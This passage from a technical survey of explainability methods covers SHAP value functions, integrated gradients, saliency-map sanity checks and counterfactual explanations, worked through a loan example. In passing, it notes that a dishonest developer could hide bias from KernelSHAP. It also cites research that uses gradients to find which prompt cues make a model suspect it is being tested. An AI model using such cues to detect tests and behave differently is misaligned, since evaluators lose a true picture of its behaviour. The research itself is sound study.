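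A positive SHAP value can mislead people into thinking that raising the feature would raise the score. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example of a score of 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2, so x has a SHAP value of +2. But 2 is the highest possible score, so any change to x would lower it.

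### The choice of reference

SHAP can also compare a case with a single reference applicant. Suppose the reference applicant has a high income, savings and no debt, and therefore scores 0.9. Income then gets an attribution of 0, because both applicants have a high income. The lack of savings gets −0.4 and debt gets −0.2, which gives the applicant's score of 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.3. Income had the largest attribution under the average reference and has none here, although the model and the applicant are the same.

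In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) show that explaining a case against a population gives the same result as explaining it against each member separately and averaging the attributions. They recommend reading every SHAP value as part of an answer to the question "why this output rather than that one?" The first explanation is about why the applicant scored 0.3 rather than 0.375, and the second is about why they scored 0.3 rather than 0.9.

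An applicant who wants to know why they were refused is probably asking something closer to the second question. Kumar and colleagues point out that the average output may be one that nobody expects, or even one that cannot occur. In this example, none of the eight types of applicant scores the average of 0.375.

A row of zeros is a common reference but a poor one if zero has no particular meaning. In the loan table, all zeros means low income, no savings and no debt, and the refused applicant's attributions are +0.3 for income, 0 for savings and −0.2 for debt. If the lender records "no savings" as 1 instead of 0, the row of zeros describes someone who has savings. The attributions become +0.45, −0.25 and −0.2, although the lender has only changed how the column is coded. In a similar example from the survey by Chen and colleagues, being male has an attribution of 0 or −10, depending on which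 sex is coded as zero.

### Interventional and conditional value functions

There are two main ways to fill in the missing features from a population. The *interventional* value function, which some papers call marginal, draws them without regard to the known features. The *conditional* one, also called observational, draws them only from cases that share the known values. If C is the set of known features and x the explained case, the definitions are

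Interventional: v(C) = average of f(x's values for C, random values for the rest)

Conditional: v(C) = average of f(X) over cases X that match x on C

The two give the same answer when features vary independently, as in the loan example, but generally differ otherwise. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) demonstrates this with a model that returns x₁ and does not use x₂. The two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 equally often, so the average output is 0.5. The case to explain has x₁ = x₂ = 1.

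| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **SHAP value of x₁** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **SHAP value of x₂** | **0** | **0.25** |

Under the conditional version, knowing x₂ reveals x₁ and therefore the output, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit. Averaging over both orders splits the credit equally. Although the model ignores x₂, this doesn't break the dummy property, because x₂ contributes to the conditional game.

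To show how this could affect an audit, Merrick and Taly imagine a removal firm whose model recommends every man and no woman. In the data, every applicant who lifts well is male. For a man who lifts well, the conditional version attributes 0.05 each to being male and to lifting ability, as if the model used both. The interventional version attributes 0.10 to being male and nothing to lifting ability, which correctly exposes the bias.

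The interventional version can give unequal attributions to features that the model treats identically. If the model instead requires applicants to be both male and good at lifting, being male gets an attribution of 0.05 and lifting ability gets 0.45. Being male does less to set this person apart, because 90% of applicants are men and only half are good lifters. Merrick and Taly find the asymmetry unintuitive. Janzing and colleagues discuss a similar case and see no fault, because a value further from the average contributes more to an unusual output. Their view follows from what SHAP measures, but the result would surprise a user who expects the attributions to describe only the model.

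### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Because that is hard to compute, they approximated it by assuming that features are independent, which in practice gives the interventional version. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right definition, because a program's inputs cause its output and anyone can change one input while leaving the others alone, however the features are related in the world. They warn other researchers against trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional averages.

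Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the choice depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how a particular model works should use the interventional version, while someone using the model to study the world may prefer the conditional one, because it spreads credit among correlated features that carry the same information.

They tested each claim. For the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, an American lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then replaced up to ten of their values, one after another, with the population average. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. They recognise that this follows almost directly from the arithmetic, since a feature's interventional SHAP value in a linear model is its weight times its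 distance from the average. The test confirms that the interventional version describes the model, but real applicants can't change some features, such as their age.

For the second claim, they took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes, and trained a sparse linear model to predict it. Conditional attributions ranked more of the 40 genes near the top than interventional ones did. But when they switched to a linear model that shares weight among correlated genes, interventional attributions also ranked more of the 40 near the top than before. A researcher can therefore deal with correlated features by changing the model instead of the value function.

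Chen and colleagues conclude that being true to the model is best for most uses of explanations. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) replies that this is itself a value judgement, which prioritises the model regardless of the setting. An auditor looking for discrimination, for example, may want explanations that are true to the data instead. In a model of five-year mortality that did not include body mass index, conditional Shapley values still gave the index some credit, because it correlates with features the model did use. Conditional values could likewise reveal that a lender's model relies on proxies for a characteristic the lender left out. However, as the removal firm example shows, they can also hide a model's direct use of such a characteristic by sharing the credit with a harmless feature.

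### A dilemma for users

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22, because each version has a serious fault. The conditional version needs an estimate of how the features vary together for every one of the 2^d coalitions. Its results also depend on which columns count as players. Suppose the lender's database holds a second copy of the savings column that the model does not use. Including the copy in the explanation lowers the refused applicant's attribution for income from 0.1875 to 0.175. The two savings columns get −0.075 each, a total of −0.15 instead of −0.1625, and debt stays at −0.1. Two auditors could therefore report different attributions for the same model if only one of them removed the duplicate.

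The interventional version combines feature values that never occur together, so its attributions depend on how the model treats impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a feature that is the product of two others. The loan formula contains such a product, I × S, which the lender could store as a fourth column. SHAP would then combine, for instance, "no savings" with "has both a high income and savings". The refused applicant's attributions would become +0.15 for income, −0.05 for savings, −0.075 for the product and −0.1 for debt. All real applicants would keep their scores, but debt would replace savings as the largest negative factor, which would change a rejection notice that listed reasons in this order. The sensitivity to impossible inputs also lets a dishonest developer hide bias from KernelSHAP, just as from LIME.

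Chen and colleagues do not think these problems count against Shapley values themselves, because each version is meaningful in its proper context. This answers the objection that the two versions contradict each other, but it doesn't explain why the numbers still differ with duplicate or product columns, where the purpose is the same.

Other researchers bring in causal knowledge. One proposal, *asymmetric* Shapley values, averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) attributes to each feature its total effect on the prediction, including its effect through other features, and separates the direct part from the indirect. For example, if a high income lets people build up savings, income could get some credit for the effect of those savings on the prediction. The user then has to know which features cause which. Kumar and colleagues consider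 the attributions' sensitivity to this knowledge a significant limitation.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley variants in high-stakes settings, describes Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each way of filling in missing features. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) recommend publishing the value function and the reference with any attributions. Without this information, readers can't tell what the attributions measure, though reporting it wouldn't settle which version is best.

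### Reducing the cost

With d features there are 2^d coalitions, and each requires an average over the reference population. Software therefore estimates Shapley values or exploits the structure of a particular type of model. Chen and colleagues surveyed 24 algorithms and found that the model-agnostic ones are more flexible but involve randomness, while those built for one type of model are much faster.

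KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's original paper, is model-agnostic and closely resembles LIME. It draws a sample of coalitions, fills in the missing features from background cases, and averages the model's outputs for each coalition. It then fits a linear model to these averages, in which a coalition of size k has the weight

(d − 1) / [(number of coalitions of size k) × k × (d − k)]

The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which forces the attributions to sum to the difference between the values of those two coalitions. If the fit includes all coalitions, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. For the loan, the six partial coalitions have equal weights, and the fit again gives +0.1875, −0.1625 and −0.1.

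With ten features, KernelSHAP gives a coalition of one or nine features 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. LIME gives the most weight to copies that keep nearly all of the original features, whereas KernelSHAP also gives high weight to nearly empty coalitions, where almost every feature value comes from the background. Its explanations are therefore less local than LIME's with a narrow kernel, even though both methods explain a single prediction.

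TreeSHAP works only for decision trees and sums of trees. A tree has no more distinct outputs than end points, so the algorithm can work through the branches instead of the coalitions. When the original version reaches a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. If a tree for the loan decision splits on income first and half the past applicants had high incomes, the algorithm would weight the two income branches equally.

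TreeSHAP is fast and free of sampling noise. Kumar and colleagues class the original version's value function as conditional, although it gives no credit to features that the trees never use. Janzing and colleagues note that the software's tree explainer has since changed to an interventional value function, so the name "TreeSHAP" alone doesn't identify which value function produced the numbers.

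### Variation between runs

The background cases are usually a random sample, and different samples can produce different explanations. In the loan example, income has the largest Shapley value in magnitude, 0.1875, followed by savings at −0.1625. Suppose the background has 100 applicants, with savings and debt still evenly spread. If 56 of them have high incomes instead of 50, the value for income falls to 0.165 and the value for savings moves to −0.167, which is now larger in magnitude. A random sample of 100 includes at least 56 high earners about one time in seven.

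Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured this variation on four datasets. They kept each trained model fixed and explained the same cases five times, with a new background of 100 rows each time. For one type of neural network, they identified the feature with the largest average attribution for each case and counted how often it ranked first. It ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs on a German credit dataset and a diabetes dataset, but in only 70.2% on Give Me Some Credit, a larger credit dataset. On that dataset, two runs of the same case had different top features 42.9% of the time.

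That dataset has ten features and therefore 1,024 coalitions, which is as many as KernelSHAP could use. It did not need to leave any out, so most of the variation probably came from the background sample. The attributions themselves changed very little. By the researchers' measure of distance between attributions, almost none of the repeated runs differed by more than a random benchmark. The order changed because many attributions were close together, as they are in the loan example. A user who looks at the sizes of the attributions could reasonably call these explanations stable, but an applicant who receives only the top reason could get a different one from another run.

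A method that picks more representative background rows helped somewhat, raising the leading feature's share of first places on the difficult dataset to 80.3% and cutting disagreements to 32.0%. Another common remedy, replacing the background with a few cluster averages, made runs much more consistent but moved the explanations away from those computed with the full training data. For a decision tree on the same dataset, 89% of these explanations had a top three that differed from the full-data version by more than the benchmark, compared with 6% for plain random samples. Hwang and colleagues add that the clusters define a different reference population, so these explanations are not necessarily wrong.

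Rankings were generally more stable for confident predictions, but not always. Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the ranking varies. This is sensible but slow, since a single run for 9,000 cases took them about 24 hours on one graphics processor. A larger background dataset also reduces the variation, with a similar increase in computing time.

### Interactions hidden by a sum

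SHAP values add up, but the model may not be additive. The refused applicant's three numbers give no hint that savings are worth four times as much to someone on a high income. The formula

Score = 0.125 + 0.375I + 0.325S − 0.2D

has no interaction at all, yet it has the same average score, gives this applicant the same 0.3 and produces the same three SHAP values. The models behave differently elsewhere. With this formula, a person with a low income, savings and no debt would score 0.45 and get the loan, whereas the lender never lends to anyone on a low income.

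One response is to report what the sum leaves out. The SHAP values imply an average of 0.375 + 0.1875 = 0.5625 for people with high incomes, but their true average is 0.6. The gap of 0.0375 comes from the interaction. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes a related measure, the Shapley residual, which for the interventional version captures the effects of interactions in the model. Including such a measure lets readers see that the SHAP values omit something, but it makes the explanation longer.

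Kumar and colleagues trace the problem to the additivity property. Game theorists have described this property as mathematically convenient and less innocent than the others, but without it the Shapley value would not be unique. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies its features, where the features are independent and average zero. Every feature then gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. If x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. These shares don't show how much the output would change if someone changed x₁ or x₂ by one unit, and the two effects differ by a factor of 100. A defender can reply that equal shares are still reasonable, because the expected output is zero unless both values are known.

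Because Shapley values average over coalitions, they also draw on parts of the model that don't apply to the case being explained. Amoukou and Brunel prove that Shapley values, like LIME, can therefore credit features that have no influence in that case's region. In the earlier example of a low-income applicant with no savings and a debt, neither savings nor debt can affect the loan decision. SHAP still gives each of them about −0.083, and income −0.208, because some coalitions leave income unknown and so include high earners in the average. Narrowing the reference population to people on low incomes would remove the problem, but the user would have to know in advance that savings and debt matter only for high earners.

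Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, object to averaging a feature's contributions over all orders when the aim is to select features. In their example, X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and only X₃ influences the outcome directly. Once X₃ is known, the other two add nothing, but their Shapley values are 2/6 and 5/6, against 11/6 for X₃. They instead take the smallest contribution over all orders, which correctly gives X₁ and X₂ zero. This works less well with exact duplicates, as in the conditional version of the copy example above. Each feature adds nothing once the other is known, so the minimum is zero for both and neither would be selected.

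### A decisive feature with a score of zero

The most severe criticism is that SHAP can give zero to the very feature that settles the output. Létoffé and colleagues demonstrate this with a small regression tree, a decision tree that outputs numbers. It has two yes/no features:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |

The output at (1, 1) is 1. Changing x₂ has no effect while x₁ = 1, but changing x₁ alone raises the output to 3/2. Yet when all four inputs are equally common, the SHAP value of x₁ is 0 and that of x₂ is 0.25.

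The Shapley value of x₁ is zero because its contributions in the two possible orders cancel out. The average output is 0.75. Learning first that x₁ = 1 raises the expected output to 1, a contribution of +0.25. If x₂ = 1 is known first, the expected output is 1.25, the average of 1 and 3/2, and learning x₁ lowers it to 1, a contribution of −0.25. For x₂, the contributions are +0.5 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which average to 0.25. There is no sampling error and the features are independent, so neither a larger background dataset nor switching between the two main kinds of value function would change the result.

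The exact zero in this example requires x₂ to equal 1 half the time, but the misleading ranking does not. If x₂ equalled 1 in only a quarter of cases, independently of x₁, the SHAP values would be 0.125 for x₁ and 0.375 for x₂. The decisive feature, x₁, would no longer seem irrelevant, but it would still rank second. Létoffé and colleagues also describe models with continuous features and outputs. In one of these, the output is a continuous function of the features, yet x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 0.5. An earlier critique, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), lists related failures, such as irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones. These examples do not show how often such failures occur in models that people use.

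The critics call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that SHAP goes wrong because it counts coalitions it should exclude. Létoffé and colleagues therefore propose a different value function, in which v(C) is 1 if fixing the features in C guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. They use Shapley's formula to divide this payoff among the features. In the regression tree, any coalition with x₁ guarantees the output, so x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. The corrected score is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant.

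The refused applicant's abductive explanation is "no savings and a debt", so the corrected scores are 1/2 each for savings and debt and 0 for income. Ordinary SHAP, applied to the same yes/no decision, gives savings and debt −0.29 each and income +0.21. The corrected scores make it clearer that income couldn't have prevented the refusal. But they have no sign, so they don't show whether a feature helped or hurt, and they omit that a high income brought the applicant closer to approval. They are also less informative about the exact score of 0.3, because only all three features together guarantee it and each would therefore get 1/3.

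A defender can say that SHAP and the corrected scores answer different questions. SHAP explains why the tree's output is 1 rather than the average of 0.75. Cases with x₂ = 1 have higher outputs on average, while x₁ = 1 raises the output from some starting points and lowers it from others. The corrected scores explain what keeps the output at 1. On this view, both calculations are right, and someone who understands what SHAP measures won't be misled by x₁'s score of zero.

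This defence justifies the mathematics better than common practice. Many users rank features by SHAP value and read a zero as "the model didn't use this", which is false for x₁. A feature the model ignores always has an interventional SHAP value of zero, but a feature the model uses can have a value of zero too.

Létoffé and colleagues also compared the two kinds of score on real data, using nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the corrected scores from a sample of the model's outputs. They measured how well the two scores' top five features agreed on a scale from 0 to 1, with extra weight on the first few. Average agreement on eleven datasets ranged from about zero for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers, and was below 0.55 on nine. They conclude that researchers should reassess the most significant findings in publications that rely on SHAP. That would follow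 if the corrected scores were the right standard for those publications. If researchers wanted to know which features moved a prediction away from the average, low agreement with nuSHAP is not evidence of an error.

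## Gradients and integrated gradients

LIME and SHAP both require running a model on many altered inputs, which is slow when the input is a photograph with tens of thousands of pixels. Computing gradients is faster but requires access to a neural network's internals. The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Back-propagation, which is also used to train networks, can compute this rate for every feature in a single backward pass.

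### The gradient at one input

Gradients are defined only for continuous features, so we let each feature of the loan model take any value from 0 to 1. The gradient is then 0.3 + 0.3S for income, 0.1 + 0.3I for savings and −0.2 for debt. For the refused applicant (I = 1, S = 0, D = 1), the gradients are 0.3, 0.4 and −0.2. Savings have the largest gradient even though the applicant has no savings, because the score would rise fastest if savings grew. LIME's coefficients approach these gradients as its kernel narrows.

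The loan score is linear in each feature, so the gradient is also the exact effect of changing a feature from 0 to 1. When a score is not linear in a feature, the gradient describes only the effect of small changes.

The gradient also describes the score rather than the decision. A slight change in the features cannot raise the score from 0.3 to the threshold of 0.45, so the gradient of the yes/no decision is zero for all three features. Decision trees have a similar problem because their output is constant between splits.

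### Saliency maps

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) displayed gradients as images. They computed the gradient of the network's score for one class, such as "dog", with respect to each pixel and took its absolute value. For colour images, they kept the largest of each pixel's three absolute values, one per colour channel. In the resulting saliency map, the brighter a pixel is, the more a small change to it would affect the score.

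They expected these pixels to lie on the object, and tested this in a 2013 competition to locate objects in photographs. Their method had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, although their network had been trained only on image labels, without marked locations. The maps evidently marked roughly the right place, but the result is weaker evidence about their finer details, because a separate colour-matching step spread the bright areas over the rest of the object.

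For the refused applicant, a saliency map would show 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. Without the signs, nobody could tell that debt lowers the score.

### Zero gradients for features that matter

A more serious problem, called saturation, is that the gradient can be zero or close to it even when setting the feature to 0 would greatly change the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function of one feature that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, yet the output would be 0 if x were 0. Sarpong and Commey give an example in which the function never becomes completely flat. Its output is 1 − e^(−5x), which is 0.993 at x = 1, but the gradient there is only 0.034.

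Saturation is a problem especially when explaining confident predictions, because once an input contains plenty of evidence for a class, a little more or less may hardly change the score.

### Averaging along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed *integrated gradients* to fix this. The method starts from a reference input x′, moves in a straight line to the explained input x, and averages each feature's gradient along the way. It then multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

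IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the path covered. In the saturated example, with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in output.

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. On each tiny step of the path, the change in score is the sum of each feature's gradient times the change in that feature, and adding up the steps gives the total change. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of f(x) − f(x′), though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Users can check the total and add points if the error is too large.

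The refused applicant's score of 0.3 gives these attributions from three references:

| Reference (I, S, D) | Reference score | Income | Savings | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.2 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.3 | +0.45 | −0.25 | −0.2 | 0 |

With (0, 0, 0) as the reference, savings get an attribution of zero, although having savings would have raised the score to 0.7 and secured the loan. The applicant and the reference both have S = 0, so the formula multiplies the gradient of 0.4 by a distance of zero. A feature that equals its reference value always gets zero, even when its absence is the reason for the refusal. An applicant who sees only these attributions would not learn that savings could help.

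These numbers match SHAP's when both use the same single references, but the methods can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of its two features, with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give the whole output of 1 to the first feature, which is the smaller one all along the path, while Shapley's rule gives each feature half. The researchers call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

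The methods also use different inputs. With a single reference, SHAP gives the model only combinations of the applicant's values and the reference's, while integrated gradients depend on the values in between. Suppose the lender squared the product I × S in the formula. No real applicant's score would change, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. But with (0, 1, 0) as the reference, the integrated gradients attributions for income and savings would change from +0.45 and −0.25 to +0.35 and −0.15. This makes integrated gradients a poor choice for yes/no features.

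Other paths between the same two inputs give the same total but can divide it differently among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line because it treats interchangeable features equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and prove uniqueness under different conditions.

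### Choosing a reference for images

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that contains no signal and has a score near zero. For images they use a black picture. But the blackest pixels would then get attributions of zero, even if the network recognises a black cat by its fur. Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zero reference almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average picture. They cite a study in which switching from a zero reference to an average one could reverse the sign of most attributions.

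Another option, *expected gradients*, averages the attributions over many references from the training data. With all eight kinds of loan applicant as references, it gives the refused applicant the same attributions as SHAP does with that population.

Integrated gradients can expose faults in a network even with a simple reference. Sundararajan and colleagues applied them to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, and found that several atoms had identical attributions despite being bonded to different neighbours. A flaw in the network's design prevented it from fully combining information about atoms with information about their bonds. In a network that classifies questions, they found that the name "charles" counted as a sign of a yes/no question.

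### Randomizing the weights and the labels

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. They proposed two tests.

The weight-randomization test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the saliency maps before and after. The label-randomization test trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map hardly changes in these tests, it can't be showing what the original network learned about the classes.

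| Method | How it makes a map | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the gradient of the class score at each pixel | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Adds up the patterns found by a late layer, weighted by their average gradients | Passed |
| SmoothGrad | Averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image | Changed substantially with shuffled labels |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Multiply gradients by pixel values or by distances from the reference | Signs changed, but the pictures looked alike |
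| Guided backpropagation | Discards negative values during the backward pass | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation | Failed |

The mixed result for integrated gradients comes from multiplying by the input's difference from the reference. In a linear model, each attribution is a weight times that difference for one pixel, so random weights produce a noisy copy of the photograph. A viewer can still see the bird, even though the signs of the attributions are random. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that multiplying by the input carries its structure into the map. They also found that conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text.

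Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, responded to an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. They found that attributions from random and trained networks were uncorrelated once they kept the signs and left out pixels that were zero because of the reference. In the loan table, the refused applicant's savings likewise get zero from the reference (0, 0, 0) whatever the model's weights are, so including such values makes any two models look more alike. Their reply supports the numerical attributions, but not the usual practice of judging a map by eye.

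### Criticism of the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task affected the results. In a dataset of handwritten digits, each picture contains only the digit, so a map could reasonably highlight it for both a trained and an untrained network. They built tasks where the two maps should differ. For example, they placed a photograph from one group of objects, such as an espresso, beside a photograph from another group, such as a baboon, and trained a network to label the pair by the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for an untrained one.

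So guided backpropagation depends on the weights to some extent. This result rests on visual comparison of example maps, and it doesn't make the method informative about ordinary photographs, where Adebayo and colleagues saw almost no change.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when a network is randomized. They prove that maps of pure noise get excellent scores on a common similarity measure, because two noisy maps have nothing in common. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which gives them an advantage. Randomizing from the output down also leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the patch still has no effect on the output after randomization, and an accurate map should still leave it dark.

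In their own experiments, guided backpropagation was better than plain gradients and integrated gradients at finding regions that lowered the network's prediction when blurred. They recommend using weight randomization only to test whether the map changes at all. Sarpong and Commey likewise call the tests necessary but not sufficient.

Researchers still use weight randomization, sometimes with changes. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticized. *FedXCrop* (2026) applies the test to a crop-disease detection network, using 40 images of apple crops. With only the final classifier randomized, Grad-CAM's maps had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the originals, and SmoothGrad's had 0.75. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to 0.32 or below only when earlier layers were randomized too. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the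 test and warns against relying on its better record of locating lesions. Binder and colleagues' argument suggests a less severe interpretation, because SmoothGrad's averaging removes noise and the intact lower layers should preserve part of an accurate map.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found moderate to high changes in the maps after weight randomization, including in vision transformers, a newer type of image network. But shuffling the input's pixels changed most gradient-based maps only slightly. A map can therefore pass the weight test and still be insensitive to how the pixels are arranged.

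### Similar maps for different classes

Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" that look essentially the same. Such maps show which part of the image the network uses but not how it uses it. She criticizes researchers for showing only the map for the correct class, which hides the problem from readers.

In the loan model, if the score for "deny" is 1 minus the score for "approve", the gradients for "deny" are −0.3, −0.4 and +0.2. These differ from the gradients for "approve" only in sign, so dropping the signs is enough to make the two saliency maps identical.

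How much the maps differ between classes depends on the method. *There and Back Again* (2020) compared maps for a network's most and least likely classes and found that Grad-CAM's were negatively correlated, as one would hope. However, *CASE* (2025) reports that many methods based on a network's internal activations produce nearly identical maps for different classes, and that later variants of Grad-CAM have not solved this. Telling the most likely class from the least likely one may be an easy test. A doctor choosing between two similar diagnoses needs maps that differ between them.

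### Gradients in language models

A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers compute gradients for these numbers and combine them into one attribution per token. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses integrated gradients to find which parts of a prompt lead a model to suspect that it is being tested. *GrAInS* (2025) uses gradients to pick influential tokens and adjusts the model's behaviour based on them.

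The same calculations work on a network's internal parts. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) uses integrated gradients to measure the influence of individual neurons when deciding which to remove. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that "attribution patching", a technique in mechanistic interpretability, is a new name for gradient × input, which is equivalent to integrated gradients with a single step.

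The choice of reference is harder for text than for images, because no ordinary token represents an absence of input. Sundararajan and colleagues used embeddings of all zeros. They admitted this isn't a valid input, but argued that it works because unimportant words tend to have small embeddings. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) finds that this reference works badly in large language models. Near the zero end of the path, the model receives inputs unlike anything in its training, and the gradients there are large enough to dominate the average. In one example, early tokens received so much credit that they obscured the decisive word, "Columbia".

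*GrAInS*, by contrast, found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it compared, so the failure is probably not universal. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by using a model that learns to fill in masked tokens. This model learns that its mask token means "no information at this position", which makes the token a natural reference. Models that only predict the next token have no trained equivalent.

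## Counterfactual explanations and recourse

Feature attributions divide a model's score among the features, but a refused applicant may be more interested in a counterfactual explanation, which describes a nearby input that the model would have approved. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a lender turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the applicant with £45,000. The lender can tell the applicant this without revealing how the model works.

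### Searching for the nearest approval

By Wachter and colleagues' definition, the explanation states that the model gave one score because certain features had certain values. It then gives other values that would have produced a different score if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the changes are as small as possible. To find x′, the altered version of the input x, they solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

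where f is the model, y′ is the target score and d is a measure of distance. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving away from the original input. In practice, the algorithm finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ, and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the optimiser adjusts the input.

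To measure distance, they suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and adding up the results. The MAD is the median distance of past cases' values from the feature's median, so a given change in income counts for less if incomes vary widely. Adding up absolute changes also tends to give sparse answers, which alter few features.

The loan model shows why, if its features can take any value from 0 to 1. The refused applicant needs another 0.15. Raising savings from 0 to 1 adds 0.4 and clearing the debt adds 0.2, so the smallest total change is to raise savings to 0.375 and leave the debt as it is. If the distance is the sum of squared changes, the smallest change is to raise savings to 0.3 and reduce the debt from 1 to 0.85, because squaring makes one large change count for more than two small ones.

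Neither answer is usable, because an applicant either has savings or doesn't. If only 0 and 1 are allowed, gaining savings (a score of 0.7) and clearing the debt (0.5) each bring approval with one change, so counting changes gives no reason to prefer either. Dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) can't reliably settle the choice, because the MAD for savings is zero if fewer than half of past applicants have them, and the formula then divides by zero.

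Wachter and colleagues had similar trouble with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They searched for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. The search returned impossible values for race, such as 0.3 and −1, so they tried each allowed value in turn and kept the closer answer. These are the results for one black student:

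| Distance measure | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Actual values) | 3.3 | 28.0 | black |
| Squared changes | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared changes, adjusted for each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Absolute changes divided by the MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

All three answers correctly describe the network, although a grade average of 5.3 is outside the usual American scale. They also show that the student's race affected the prediction.

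### Diverse, plausible and feasible changes

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, a method that returns several counterfactuals so that people can choose between them. It minimises

average miss + λ₁ × average distance from the input − λ₂ × diversity

Two counterfactuals a distance s apart have a diversity of 1 − 1/(1 + s)², which is zero if they are identical. Suppose s is the share of the three loan features on which they differ. "Gain savings" and "clear the debt" differ on two features, so their diversity is 0.64. "Gain savings" and "do both" differ on one, so theirs is 0.44. DiCE would select the first pair, which is also closer to the applicant's current situation.

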